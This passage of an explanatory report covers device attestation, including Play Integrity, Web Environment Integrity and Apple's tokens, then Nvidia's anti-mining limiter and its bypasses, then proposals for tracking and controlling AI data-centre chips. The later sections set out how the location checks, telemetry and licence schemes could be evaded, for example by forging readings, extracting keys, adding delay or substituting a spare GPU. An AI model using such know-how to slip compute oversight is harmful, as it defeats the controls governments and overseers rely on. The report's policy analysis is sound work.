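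GrapheneOS wants each app's developer to accept its keys. Retr0id, a commenter on the technology forum Hacker News, pointed out that this would still be an approved list, which would leave out other unofficial systems. Another commenter added that it would also leave out copies of GrapheneOS that people build for themselves. The change would let banks and publishers each write their own list instead of all relying on Google's, but a small project would still have to persuade every one of them to include it.

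GrapheneOS rejected Unified Attestation, a European alternative to Google's service, for a similar reason. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported in March that GrapheneOS objected to phone vendors managing the list and argued that companies selling phones should not decide which operating systems may run apps. The project asked developers to boycott the scheme.

### European identity wallets and age checks

European governments are introducing digital identity wallets, phone apps that hold official documents and can prove the holder's age. In February 2025, users asked the developers of the European Union's wallet to remove its Play Integrity requirement. They reported that it excluded older phones, phones with unlocked boot loaders, and phones running GrapheneOS or LineageOS.

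A separate EU age-verification app caused a bigger argument that July. According to its published notes, future versions would use Play Integrity and Apple's equivalent, App Attest. PPC Land quoted project documentation that defined a "genuine" Android phone partly by whether Google had licensed its operating system. Anyone who compiled the app from its published source code would also fail the check, because their copy would not have come from Google Play.

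Scytales, the company developing the app, called for patience. Its co-founder Anna Seddigh said that Play Integrity was only one way to verify a device, and that the app would probably support key attestation too. Biometric Update's *EU Age Verification app integrity checks won’t depend on Google, Apple* presented this as reassurance. But the app is a template from which other developers build their own versions, so a national version could leave out key attestation even if Scytales offered it.

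Daniel Micay, a GrapheneOS developer, urged the project to use key attestation, according to heise online's *Too much Google*. That would help some Android users but not people whose phones run a system that isn't based on Android. Günther (2026), who develops software for Linux phones, complained in October that the EU wallet project did not even want to look at alternatives to Android and iOS.

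Danny Lämmerhirt of Waag, a Dutch research institute, argued in an article that governments risk making society dependent on private companies by building these checks into public infrastructure. Holwerda (2026), in *European digital ID wallets are a gift to Google and Apple*, agreed and said that banking and government services should not require an iPhone or Google's version of Android. A wallet needs some defence against theft and copying, which attestation can provide. The objection is strongest where a citizen has no other convenient way to prove the same thing. Denmark's MitID and Norway's BankID, two existing identity schemes, also depend on Android or iOS but offer a separate physical device to people without a suitable phone.

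### Competition complaints and Google's replies

Some GrapheneOS users have complained to the European Commission under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest technology platforms. One user posted the Commission's reply in *I complained to the European Comission Digital Markets Act Team*. The Commission's staff said they would take the information about Play Integrity into account but did not announce an investigation.

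In July 2026 the European Commission ordered Google to give other companies better access to 11 Android features that matter to AI services. The decision, summarised in the Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, does not settle whether Google must certify rival versions of Android or let them pass its checks.

Google's main reply is that Play Integrity does not block anybody, because developers choose how to act on its signals. That is accurate when the developer is Volkswagen or a bank. But Google defines each level and steers developers away from the direct method that would let them admit GrapheneOS. Google is also a relying party, and in 2024 it used the check to stop unofficial systems from sending RCS messages, the successor to text messages, apparently to reduce spam.

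GrapheneOS renewed its accusations against Google and Apple in May 2026. Neither company had replied publicly when Android Authority published *GrapheneOS says Google is making life harder for rival operating systems* (2026).

### Web Environment Integrity

In spring 2023 Google engineers proposed a similar system for websites, called Web Environment Integrity. A site would ask the visitor's browser for a token. The browser would get the token from an attester, probably the maker of the operating system, which would sign a statement about the browser and device. The site would then decide whether to trust it.

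The engineers wanted to help sites detect automated visitors and false clicks on advertisements. Sites often do this by fingerprinting the browser, combining details such as screen size and installed fonts to recognise an individual device. Fingerprinting also lets companies track people across the web. The announcement, *Intent to Prototype*, promised a lasting defence against abuse that would protect users' privacy. Google planned to start with Chrome on phones and with WebView, the component that displays web pages inside Android apps.

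The engineers knew that sites might start refusing visitors without tokens. They considered a holdback, in which browsers that could attest would deliberately fail to do so for a small share of visitors. With a 5% holdback, an online shop that refused everyone without a token would turn away 5,000 of every 100,000 genuine visitors whose browsers could attest.

A site could still use the tokens to estimate fraud. With a 5% holdback, about 95% of visits from devices able to attest would carry a token. If 57% of the clicks on an advertisement carried a token, then about 60% of the clicks (57 divided by 95) came from such devices. The other 40% might have come from bots, or from people with old computers or unusual browsers.

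This was a clever attempt to let sites use attestation for statistics without letting them exclude users, but it depended on browser makers keeping the holdback in place. At a meeting of the World Wide Web Consortium, which develops web standards, Google's representatives accepted that feedback had shown the idea "didn't go far enough". According to the minutes, from W3C (2023), the reason was that neither browsers nor users would have an incentive to maintain the holdback, and users could override it. A user whose token was withheld would face more puzzles and refusals than one with a token, and so would have a reason to switch the holdback off. Once most people had done so, a site could refuse the rest without losing many visitors.

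Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, opposed the whole proposal. It argued that any browser that follows common standards should be able to use the web, and that attempts to detect non-human visitors would hinder assistive technology, archives and search engines. Brave, another browser maker, said it would not include the feature. Educated Guesswork's *The endpoint of Web Environment Integrity is a closed Web* warned of the long-term danger.

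The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) also objected. Its *WEI?* predicted that some sites would block everybody without an "approved" browser and operating system, and that new browsers would find it harder to get started. Google's engineers had acknowledged the second risk. A new browser would need attesters to vouch for it and sites to accept it before it had many users. GrapheneOS has the same difficulty with apps.

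Many critics also feared that sites would use the tokens to shut out people who block advertisements. Interfering with browser extensions was not a goal of the proposal, so a token would not have needed to show whether a browser had an ad blocker. But a site could have accepted only browsers that did not support ad blockers, which at the time included Chrome on Android phones.

Protest against Google's Web Integrity API proposal spread in July 2023, and Google dropped it that November. 9to5Google's *Chrome not proceeding with Web Integrity API* noted that many people had compared the proposal to DRM. Google kept a narrower plan for media players inside Android apps, where developers could already use Play Integrity for attestation of the phone.

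### Apple's Private Access Tokens

Apple had introduced attestation for websites a year earlier, with much less protest. Its Private Access Tokens let a site skip the CAPTCHA when a visitor is using a genuine Apple device. Apple checks the device, and a separate company issues the token with a blind signature, a method of signing a number without seeing it.

A small example uses remainders on division by 33. The issuer's public power is 3 and its secret power is 7.

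1. The iPhone chooses 5 as the token's number and 2 as a random disguise. It computes 5 × 2³ = 40, which leaves 7, and sends 7 to the issuer.
2. Once Apple has vouched for the phone, the issuer computes 7⁷, which leaves 28, and sends 28 back.
3. The iPhone removes the disguise by dividing 28 by 2. The signature is 14.
4. The website receives 5 and 14. It computes 14³ = 2,744, which leaves 5, so the signature is valid.

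The issuer handled only 7 and 28, so it cannot recognise 5 or 14 if the website later sends it those numbers. Real tokens use numbers hundreds of digits long. The website can tell that the visitor has an approved device, but not which one.

Blind signatures protect privacy, but they don't make the scheme more open. The owner of a Linux PC has no way to get one of Apple's tokens. timesnews' *Google bins integrity API* (2023) described Apple's scheme as arguably less worrying because far fewer people used Safari than Chrome. A site that insisted on Apple's tokens would lose most of its visitors, so it had to keep the puzzle for everybody else. If Chrome had adopted attestation, sites could have come much closer to refusing people without a token. The reaction to Apple's scheme was therefore probably muted more because of Safari's smaller market share than because of the scheme's design.

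### Why attestation took hold on phones first

Google could build Play Integrity without other companies' agreement because it already certified phones, ran the main app store and had software on nearly every licensed device. It has required new phones to support hardware attestation since Android 8, released in 2017. Developers could then adopt the check one app at a time, and most of their customers never noticed. The small minority who lost access were spread across many apps and had to complain to each developer separately.

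On the web, Google needed rival browser makers to at least tolerate the proposal, and they had technical experts and a strong reason to object. Websites also had to serve hundreds of millions of PCs that could not readily provide attestation. People were used to choosing a browser and adding extensions to it, so the proposal threatened a freedom many of them already used, whereas few phone owners had ever changed their operating system.

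Attestation has since returned to the web through phones. On 23 April 2026 Google announced Cloud Fraud Defense, a successor to its reCAPTCHA puzzles. PiunikaWeb (2026) reports that when the system flags suspicious activity, it can ask the visitor to scan a QR code with a phone, which Google says proves that a human is present. Google designed the challenge to stop AI agents, which can now solve many of the old image puzzles.

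heise online's *Google's new reCAPTCHA* warned that Android versions without Google's software could have trouble, because the challenge needs Google Play services. GrapheneOS says that it needs a certified phone. Writing for EFF in July 2026, Doctorow called the new check "every bit as bad as WEI was".

Google currently describes the scan as experimental and offers visual and audio puzzles to people who cannot complete it, so a person without a suitable phone can still get in. That would change if Google or a website removed the puzzles. The scan provides no information about the software on the PC that displays the code. A Linux user can therefore pass with an iPhone or an ordinary Android phone. Someone whose Android phone has no Google software has to solve a puzzle, even if their PC runs Windows.

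## Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining with gaming cards

In February 2021 Nvidia, the largest maker of graphics chips, announced a gaming card that would slow down a calculation used in cryptocurrency mining, whoever owned the card. The card applied this limit inside the owner's PC and reported nothing to anyone, whereas in the earlier cases a company judged the state of a computer and then refused to serve it. Nvidia's limit is probably the closest precedent for controlling what people compute on hardware they bought for home use.

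Nvidia's limit targeted the mining of Ethereum, a cryptocurrency that then paid new coins to people whose computers won a continuous guessing contest. Each guess was a hash calculation, and the chip on a graphics card (the GPU) could make tens of millions of guesses a second. *NVIDIA Nerfs Ethereum Hash Rate & Launches CMP Dedicated Mining Hardware* (Smith and Cutress, 2021) reported that Nvidia's fastest gaming card could earn about $15 a day and that professional miners were buying cards by the pallet. Gamers faced shortages and very high prices.

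### How the limit worked

*GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* (Wuebbling, 2021), Nvidia's first announcement of the limit, covered only the new RTX 3060. The card's driver, the software through which the operating system uses the card, would look for "specific attributes" of Ethereum mining and, if it found them, cut the mining speed by about half. In May Nvidia extended the limit to newly made RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards and labelled their boxes "Lite Hash Rate" (LHR).

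Ethereum mining was unusually easy to recognise. The GPU spent most of its time fetching data from random places in memory, so memory speed limited how fast it could mine. Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA To Extend Ethereum Throttle to GeForce RTX 3080, 3070, & 3060*, wrote that this made mining easy to distinguish from games and even from other computing work, and had not seen the limit slow anything else on the RTX 3060. Miners also could not disguise the calculation by altering it, because the rest of the Ethereum network would have rejected their answers.

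The detection was narrow, and Tom's Hardware's *Despite Nvidia's Anti-Mining Lock, RTX 3060 Can Still Earn Up To $7* reported that the card mined other cryptocurrencies at full speed.

Nvidia also had to stop owners from installing a driver without the limit. It published few details but told PC Gamer that a "secure handshake" linked the driver, the chip and the card's firmware, according to TechRadar's *Cryptominers have already cracked Nvidia's RTX 3060 hash rate limiter*. The card checked that Nvidia had signed its driver and firmware. On the cards announced in May, the firmware also rejected any driver older than version 466.71, since older drivers had no limit for those models. The arrangement resembled Secure Boot, except that Nvidia gave owners no way to add their own key or switch off the check.

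Nvidia said it would not slow cards it had already sold. It probably had no practical way to do so, as Smith and Cutress pointed out, because owners could keep using the drivers they had.

### How long it held

Nvidia caused the first failure in March 2021, when it gave developers and Windows testers a driver, version 470.05, containing internal code that removed the limit on the RTX 3060 in some configurations. Nvidia withdrew the driver, but people had already copied it. The card accepted the driver because its signature was genuine, and the driver had no expiry date, so Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*, expected miners to be able to use it indefinitely. In mid-May Nvidia began shipping revised RTX 3060 cards with a stronger limit, but it could not make owners of the first cards give up the faulty driver.

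Other companies' software then gradually bypassed the limit. In August 2021 NiceHash, which makes mining software, announced a way to mine at 70% of full speed. On 8 May 2022 TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Announces That They Have Fully Unlocked NVIDIA Lite Hash Rate Cards* reported that the software reached full speed on every limited model except the RTX 3050 and one version of the RTX 3080. NiceHash raised those two to about 90% later that month.

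Between those two releases, a criminal group called Lapsus$ broke into Nvidia's network. The group had eight to ten known members, mainly in Britain and Brazil, according to the US Cyber Safety Review Board (CSRB (2023)). It claimed to have stolen more than a terabyte of data, including source code for drivers and firmware. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Hackers who stole data from Nvidia demand the chipmaker remove cryptomining limitations* (2022) describes how the group first demanded that Nvidia remove the mining limit, then on 1 March also demanded that it make its drivers open source. Nvidia confirmed the breach but kept the limit. Lapsus$ said it was helping both gamers and miners, but PC Gamer's *Hacker group threatens to release bypass of Nvidia's hash rate limiter* observed that gamers and miners wanted opposite things.

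Reports on one model, the RTX 3080 Ti, show the limit's decline. The testers used different settings, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

| When | Conditions | Millions of guesses per second |
|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | Limit working | 58 |
| Before the May 2022 release | Limit still on | 77 |
| May 2022 | NiceHash's full unlock | 108 to 110 |
| October 2022 | Nvidia's own driver, limit removed | 112 |

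The first figure comes from a Chinese social media post that Shilov reported in *Tests Preview Limits of Nvidia's Crypto-Limited RTX 3060 LHR, RTX 3080 Ti*. The next two come from a test in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's LHR Limiter Has Fallen, But Gamers Shouldn't Worry*. The testers had probably been using one of the partial workarounds before the full one appeared, since 77 is 70% of 110.

On 15 September 2022, Ethereum switched to a system that needs no mining. About four weeks later, TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (2022) reported that Nvidia's latest driver had dropped the limit and that the release notes did not mention the change.

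### Whether gamers got more cards

The consulting firm Jon Peddie Research estimated that 25% of the graphics cards shipped in the first quarter of 2021, about 700,000, went to miners and speculators. PC Gamer's *Cryptominers grabbed 25% of all GPUs at the start of 2021* cautioned that the estimate rested on large assumptions and covered only professional operations. The estimate is also of little use for judging the limit's effect, because Nvidia had only one model with the limit on sale that quarter, and only for the last five weeks.

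The limit reduced the profit from mining but did not eliminate it. In March 2021 an RTX 3060 running at full speed made a profit of about $5 a day, so at its list price of $329 it would have paid for itself in 66 days. If the limit halved that profit, the card would have taken about 132 days. Most buyers paid more than the list price, but a miner who expected the boom to last a year still had a reason to buy, especially once the cards without the limit had sold out.

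The end of the mining boom did far more for gamers than Nvidia's limit had. Prices were falling when the limit was defeated in May 2022, and Tom's Hardware found some cards at or below list price that month. If the limit had been keeping miners away, its defeat should have brought them back and pushed prices up. Even without the limit, an RTX 3080 Ti then earned about $3.50 a day from mining and needed nearly a year to pay for itself.

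Notebookcheck quoted miners who called the limit "pointless" and said it had not discouraged them. Those comments are weak evidence, because miners who had been discouraged had less reason to discuss it. The limit may have steered some miners towards cards without it in the first few months. Smith and Cutress predicted in February 2021 that Nvidia could not overcome supply and demand, and the price record mostly supports their prediction.

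Nvidia also had commercial reasons for the limit. On the day it announced the limit, it also announced a line of mining-only cards. These had no video outputs, so they could not flood the second-hand gaming market after a crash, as used cards had after the previous boom. The fastest made 86 million guesses a second on 320 watts, while an unlimited RTX 3080 made 98 million on 224 watts, so the mining-only cards were poor value for miners unless they were cheap.

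Some owners objected because they played games on their cards and mined when they weren't playing. Comments from readers of the security company Sophos included that complaint, a question about whether the limit broke competition law, and some praise. The label on the box partly addressed the objection because buyers of the later cards could see that the cards were limited, but it didn't help people who wanted an unlimited card when the shops had none.

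### Recognising an AI model on a gaming card

Cryptocurrency mining was about as easy to detect as any workload a chip maker might want to limit. Language models would be harder to single out. To write each word, a language model multiplies large tables of numbers, called matrices, by other numbers and adds up the results. DLSS, the Nvidia feature that sharpens the picture in many games, uses a smaller neural network that does the same kind of arithmetic, so a driver that slowed all matrix multiplication would also slow those games.

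It would also slow scientific work. Wuebbling's announcement listed weather simulation, gene sequencing and deep learning among the uses of gaming cards, and science and AI have since become harder to separate. *Minos* (2026), which groups GPU programs by their power and memory use, includes scientific programs that contain neural networks. One of them, OpenFold, predicts the shapes of proteins.

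A driver could check for subtler signs, such as the pattern of memory use while a popular program writes an answer. But a person running a language model can change this pattern much more freely than a miner could. They can use a smaller model, a compressed copy or different software and still get a useful answer.

The best evidence on gaming cards comes from Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*. They took nine basic readings, including power draw, temperature and memory use, once a second on nine Nvidia GPU models, three of which were consumer models, including the RTX 5080 and 5090. Their classifier distinguished with 98.2% accuracy between training an AI model and other work, such as running a finished model, rendering, mining or scientific computing.

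Most home users of AI run finished models rather than train new ones. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier puts a chatbot answering a question in the same group as a rendering program, so its accuracy does not show how well a driver could tell the two apart. The results also carried over less well between consumer cards than between data-centre cards. When the classifier was trained on a single model of consumer card and tested on data-centre GPUs, its accuracy often fell below 50%.

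Small error rates matter more on home PCs, where the forbidden activity would be rare. The classifier caught about 99% of the real training and wrongly flagged about 3% of the other work as training. If 100 out of 100,000 sessions on gaming cards involved training, the classifier would flag 99 of them along with about 3,060 innocent sessions, so 97% of its alarms would be false. Somebody who played a game every evening would find it slowed about once a month. The operator could reduce false alarms by setting a stricter threshold, but the classifier would then miss more of the training.

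A data centre can declare what its chips are supposed to be doing. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) uses such a declaration to detect work that does not match it. A home PC, however, has no fixed list of permitted work.

### Restricting without reporting

Nvidia enforced its limit without attestation. The driver detected the mining calculation and slowed it, even on a PC that never went online, so nobody had to learn who was mining. A government or company could in principle restrict some other use of home computers in the same way, without watching anyone. Such a scheme would avoid the arguments against surveillance, but it would still be open to Stallman's objection that the computer disobeys its owner.

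*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma and Forzani, 2026) describes similarly selective controls, which would slow AI work by restricting parts of a GPU's memory system. In a simulation of the A100, a data-centre chip, increasing the delay in one shared memory store to eight times normal cut the speed of writing an answer by 80% but barely affected the reading of the prompt. Cutting the store to an eighth of its size mainly slowed the reading of the prompt instead. The controls would be built into the chip, so replacing the driver could not remove them.

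Ma and Forzani leave open what would trigger the chip to act. One option they mention is a classifier on the chip, which would not report to anyone but would depend on progress in understanding what AI models are doing. The other is a signed command from a trusted authority. The authority would need a reason to send the command, and unless it went to every chip at once, finding that reason would probably require collecting information about particular users.

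A scheme that doesn't report to its maker is better for privacy but much harder to repair. Riot could turn players away until they updated their firmware, whereas Nvidia had no continuing hold over its customers. It could change the cards it had yet to make, but owners of the first RTX 3060s could keep using a driver that let them mine without the limit.

Slowing a calculation also deters some people more than others. Halving a miner's speed halves the miner's income, while a person who wants a language model to answer one question still gets the same answer after waiting twice as long. Ma and Forzani argue that a slower chip buys time to investigate, or pushes the user towards a weaker model. That makes sense for an AI agent attacking a network in real time, but it does little to stop someone who is willing to wait ten minutes for harmful instructions.

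## How AI chips could attest to their location and workload

Nvidia had no continuing control over the gaming cards it sold to miners. Some governments and researchers want such control over the far more powerful chips in AI data centres, largely because smugglers keep getting those chips past US export controls. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Proposals range from having a chip prove its identity to sealing it in a case with a second processor that can stop it from working.

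### Identity and firmware

In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) reports that the alleged scheme used non-working replica servers, with labels and serial-number stickers, to hide from inspectors that the real ones were missing. A replica with copied stickers still could not sign a message with the key inside a real chip.

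*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes three security features of Nvidia's H100, a data-centre GPU launched in 2022: a root key that Nvidia fuses into the chip at the factory, a form of Secure Boot that accepts only signed firmware, and signed reports on the chip's state. Nvidia built these features for confidential computing, which lets a company run its work on a rented GPU inside a trusted execution environment that the machine's owner can't read.

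Nvidia also uses attestation in Fleet Intelligence, a free monitoring service for data-centre GPUs. The check runs daily or on request:

1. A program on the server asks the GPU for measurements of its firmware and configuration.
2. The GPU signs them with a key whose certificate leads back to Nvidia.
3. The program sends the signed measurements to Nvidia's attestation service.
4. The service compares them with reference values that Nvidia produced when it built the firmware, and returns a pass or a fail.

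This is very close to a TPM quote, but the shortage of reference values that Garrett described for PCs doesn't arise, because Nvidia writes both the GPU's firmware and the reference values.

GPU attestation is commercially available, although Fleet Intelligence can attest only Nvidia's two newer generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, and not the H100. A pass shows that the GPU is genuine and its firmware unaltered, but not where the GPU is or what it is computing.

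A trusted execution environment could in principle also attest to a chip's workload. For instance, a developer might prove that a model had gone through a particular safety test without revealing the model. Ansari classes this as research. One obstacle was that in 2025 Nvidia's confidential computing did not yet cover work spread over several GPUs, and training a leading model takes thousands.

The other obstacle is physical attack. In 2025, researchers with physical access and modest equipment broke the attestation of several server processors. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) reports Nvidia's position that its confidential computing does not cover advanced physical attacks. A cloud customer can accept that risk if the server is in a guarded building, but a government cannot if it suspects the building's owner.

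### Location from signal delay

To check a chip's location, a "landmark" server at a known place sends it a random number. The chip signs the number and sends it back, and the server times the round trip. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond. If the answer takes 10 milliseconds, the signal spent 5 of them on each leg on average, so the chip is within 1,000 km. In general:

maximum distance = ½ × round-trip time × signal speed

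Suppose a company has permission to use a chip in Singapore, where there is a landmark. The Chinese island of Hainan is nearly 2,000 km away.

| Round trip | The chip is within | What the landmark's operator can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 2 ms | 200 km | It is in Singapore or close by |
| 10 ms | 1,000 km | It is too close to be on Hainan or the Chinese mainland |
| 30 ms | 3,000 km | It could be in Singapore or in southern China |
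| No answer | – | It may be switched off, disconnected or hidden |

A quick answer is therefore good evidence of where a chip is, but a slow one proves little. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) points out that whoever controls the server can always add delay, so the method needs honest landmarks near the places where chips are supposed to be. If a chip always answers slowly, or never answers, investigators have a reason to visit.

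Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, argues that attackers can only add delay, not remove it. That holds if the verifier assumes that signals travel at the full speed of light in fibre. But real cables take detours and routers delay signals, so a verifier may assume a lower speed to draw a smaller circle. At an assumed 100 km per millisecond, an answer after 20 milliseconds seems to put the chip within 1,000 km of Singapore. A smuggler with an almost straight private line could send that answer from Hainan. Avellar and Grunewald list fast private lines among the ways to cheat, along with taking control of a landmark.

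The method also depends on the chip's key staying secret. If smugglers extracted it, they could ship the chip to China and leave a cheap computer in Singapore to sign the answers. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose identifying each GPU by small physical differences instead of a stored key. They re-identified GPUs with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small-scale tests.

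Researchers have demonstrated a basic version of delay-based location on H100s. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware would cost under $1 million and the landmarks $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The method can't find a chip that smugglers divert before anyone installs it, because the chip has to be running and connected.

The fullest assessment is *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University. It judged location methods by whether they were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only signal timing and physical inspection met all four criteria. Tavenner adds that the researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and that inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than signal timing did.

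CSET still gave the idea only qualified support. It expected location checks to produce leads and raise smugglers' costs, but said the checks' "significant shortcomings" had received too little attention. It recommended inspections to follow up suspicious results, and wanted a certified third party to run the landmark servers to avoid conflicts of interest.

Nvidia has gone ahead with its own monitoring software. When it announced the software in late 2025, Nvidia described it as an optional service that customers would install themselves, and said its GPUs had no tracking hardware, kill switches or backdoors. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* later reported that cloud companies had to join the monitoring programme to become official partners.

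According to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026), Nvidia made Fleet Intelligence compulsory on 30 November 2026 for "neoclouds" (newer companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. The system covers more than 100,000 GPUs and uses server data and signal delay to check whether they are where they should be, according to *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (EconoTimes, 2026).

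In about a year, an optional service became a condition of doing business for some customers, without a new law or any change to chips already in use. The company that sells the chips also checks them, which is the conflict of interest CSET wanted to avoid.

### Evidence about use

Fleet Intelligence also collects readings such as power use, temperature, memory traffic and how busy each GPU is. H100s have internal counters that count calculations. But these readings usually pass through a server the operator controls, and Monfared and colleagues warn that the operator can reset, forge or suppress them. Ansari cites classifiers that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy in cooperative data centres, but notes that nobody has systematically tested them against operators who disguise their work.

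Monfared and colleagues therefore assume that both the server and the GPU's firmware may be untrustworthy. They give the GPU a puzzle and time how long it takes to solve it, on the principle that a GPU busy with other work will take longer. They tested four kinds of puzzle.

| Test | What the GPU has to do | What a late answer suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Hash search | Try inputs until one gives a hash below a target | Other work is using its general-purpose cores or memory |
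| Repeated squaring | Square a number many times over | Other work is using its general-purpose cores |
| Matrix multiplication | Multiply two very large tables of numbers | Other work is using its tensor cores, which do most AI arithmetic |
| Memory check | Hash random data stored in its memory | Something has pushed the data out |

The hash search depends heavily on luck, so the verifier needs many answers before the average is reliable. Repeated squaring is more predictable. Starting with 5, each step squares the previous result and keeps the remainder after division by 77, which gives 25, 9, 4 and 16. Each step needs the previous answer, so splitting the job among a thousand processors would not speed it up.

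The team ran the tests on two Nvidia data-centre GPUs, the H100 and the older, smaller T4. On the T4, the hash search slowed moderately while a small language model was using about 2 GB of memory, and slowed more with a model using about 9 GB. On the H100, larger models also delayed the matrix puzzles more.

The memory check gave the clearest result. The researchers filled 60 GB of an H100's memory with random data and, at unpredictable moments, requested a hash that depended on that data. The hash took over 350 milliseconds longer to arrive when the data had been moved to the server's main memory. A 72-billion-parameter model was too big to fit beside the data, so it displaced some of the data and caused a noticeable delay.

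Running the three puzzles continuously used extra power and slowed legitimate work. The memory check had little of either effect, but it reserves most of the GPU's memory. On an H100, which commonly has 80 GB, it would leave 20 GB for the user. The check therefore seems better suited to a GPU that somebody has promised to leave idle than to one in normal use.

Monfared and colleagues did not set thresholds or measure how often the tests would raise false alarms, and they describe the results as signals rather than proof. They also accept that a second GPU of the same model could be used in place of the first, so a cheater with a spare H100 could pass.

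None of the four tests requires a secret key in the chip, so in principle they could run on a gaming card. The results would be much less informative there, because an answer may be late only because the owner is playing a game.

### Licences that expire

The methods described so far only supply information that someone else has to act on. A chip with an expiring licence slows down or stops on its own unless an authority keeps renewing its permission to run.

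Ansari describes several versions. In one, the chip has a usage allowance that runs down as it works and is topped up by a new signed licence. Each licence is tied to a fresh random number from the chip, so an owner cannot reuse a licence. In another, called offline licensing, a GPU slows to 1% of its normal speed when its licence runs out. A three-month training run would then take 25 years, but a ten-second chatbot answer would take only about 17 minutes.

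One design spreads the licence check over 10,000 small blocks, so that an attacker would have to defeat all of them. At 40,000 transistors each, the blocks would need 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. Ansari suspects that 40,000 is too few once designers add protection against attackers who measure a chip's power use or disturb its power supply.

Firmware might be a quicker route. In *Part II* of a study of hardware guarantees, Petrie and Aarne (2025) suggest that a manufacturer could update existing chips with new firmware that needs occasional authorisation from the manufacturer or a regulator. The signed firmware and Secure Boot that this requires already exist, but the licensing system does not.

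The scheme would also need reliable rollback protection, which stops a chip from loading older firmware. Otherwise owners could go back to a version without the licence check, much as owners of the first RTX 3060s kept the driver that had no mining limit. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says that the H100's rollback protection is probably not secure enough and that new chips might be needed.

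A relying party has no leverage over programs that run offline. Expiring licences would give the issuer leverage over these too, because the chip would need a new licence every few months to keep running any program.

The main political objection is that whoever issues the licences could shut down data centres in other countries. Ansari expects many governments to find this unacceptable. One proposed remedy is to require several governments to agree before anyone can withhold a licence.

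### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

The most ambitious design, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG), combines all these functions. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues described it in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), which they wrote for ARIA, a British government research agency. They wanted rival states to be able to check each other's promises about AI without trusting an inspector or revealing their secrets.

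A flexHEG has two main parts. The first is a tamper-proof enclosure around the AI chip and its memory. If sensors detect an attempt to open it, the device wipes its secret keys and can also destroy the chip by blowing thousands of tiny fuses. The tamper response is separate from the rest of the system so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

Inside the enclosure, a guarantee processor sits between the AI chip and the outside world, so all data and instructions pass through it. It can record what the chip does, sign statements about that activity, encrypt outgoing data, and block work that breaks a rule.

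Suppose two countries agree not to train any model with more than 10²⁵ calculations, and one of them trains a model on 10,000 chips that each perform 6 × 10²⁰. The guarantee processors add up their counts, which come to 6 × 10²⁴, and sign a statement that the total was below the limit. The other country learns that the statement is true, but learns neither the exact total nor anything else about the model.

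The rules are programmable, and the design leaves open who may change them. It could be the chip's owner alone or a group of governments. The guarantee processor could also block the chip unless it received regular firmware updates, such as every three months. Petrie and colleagues want the whole design to be open source so that outsiders can look for backdoors. This would make it more open than most TPMs are to PC owners.

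Nobody has built a complete flexHEG. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but expect early ones to compromise on security. Petrie and Aarne hoped for deployment at scale by 2027, to catch the current wave of data-centre construction. But they estimated that designing the hardware into new chips and waiting for those chips to replace older ones in leading AI work would take 3.7 to 7.9 years. They also consider adding an enclosure and a guarantee processor to existing chips. This would be quicker, but the added parts would be easier to separate from the chip.

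### How ready the parts are

Ansari rates 20 mechanisms on a four-point scale: currently deployable, near-term, requires research and development, and speculative. "Near-term" means that a mechanism needs engineering work but no fundamental research. These are the ratings for the methods described here:

| Mechanism | Rating |
|---|---|
| Recognising AI training from power and usage data | Currently deployable with cooperative operators, near-term against evasive ones |
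| Location from signal delay | Near-term in software, research if it needs strong tamper resistance |
| Attestation of the chip | Near-term with today's commercial features, research if it must resist a hostile state |
| Attestation of the work | Research |
| Counting calculations on the chip | Research |
| Expiring licences built into hardware | Research |
| Switching chips off remotely | Research technically, speculative politically |
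| Claims verified by a flexHEG | Research |

Ansari based the ratings on published work, not new tests, and took the more cautious view where sources disagreed. The methods rated ready or nearly ready mostly report on owners who cooperate, while almost all those that would constrain an unwilling owner are still being researched.

### Part by part against a PC's TPM

| Part | PC with a TPM | Nvidia data-centre GPU | Proposed flexHEG |
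|---|---|---|---|
| Root key | Endorsement key, which the TPM's maker certifies | Key fused into the GPU, which Nvidia certifies | Key that the device wipes if somebody tampers with it |
| Measured firmware | The start-up, from the PC's firmware to the Windows kernel | The GPU's own firmware and configuration | The guarantee processor's firmware, plus the AI chip's work |
| Verifier | Microsoft, an employer or another service | Nvidia's attestation service, among others | Whoever the parties agree on, including foreign governments |
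| Physical protection | Covers the TPM, not the rest of the PC | Weak against somebody who opens the server | Covers the AI chip, its memory and the guarantee processor |
| Update channel | The PC's maker or, for Pluton, also Windows Update | Firmware signed by Nvidia | Signed updates that the chip may need in order to keep running |

The first three rows describe essentially the same technology, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest using a TPM "or similar solution" to store the key that a chip would use to prove its location.

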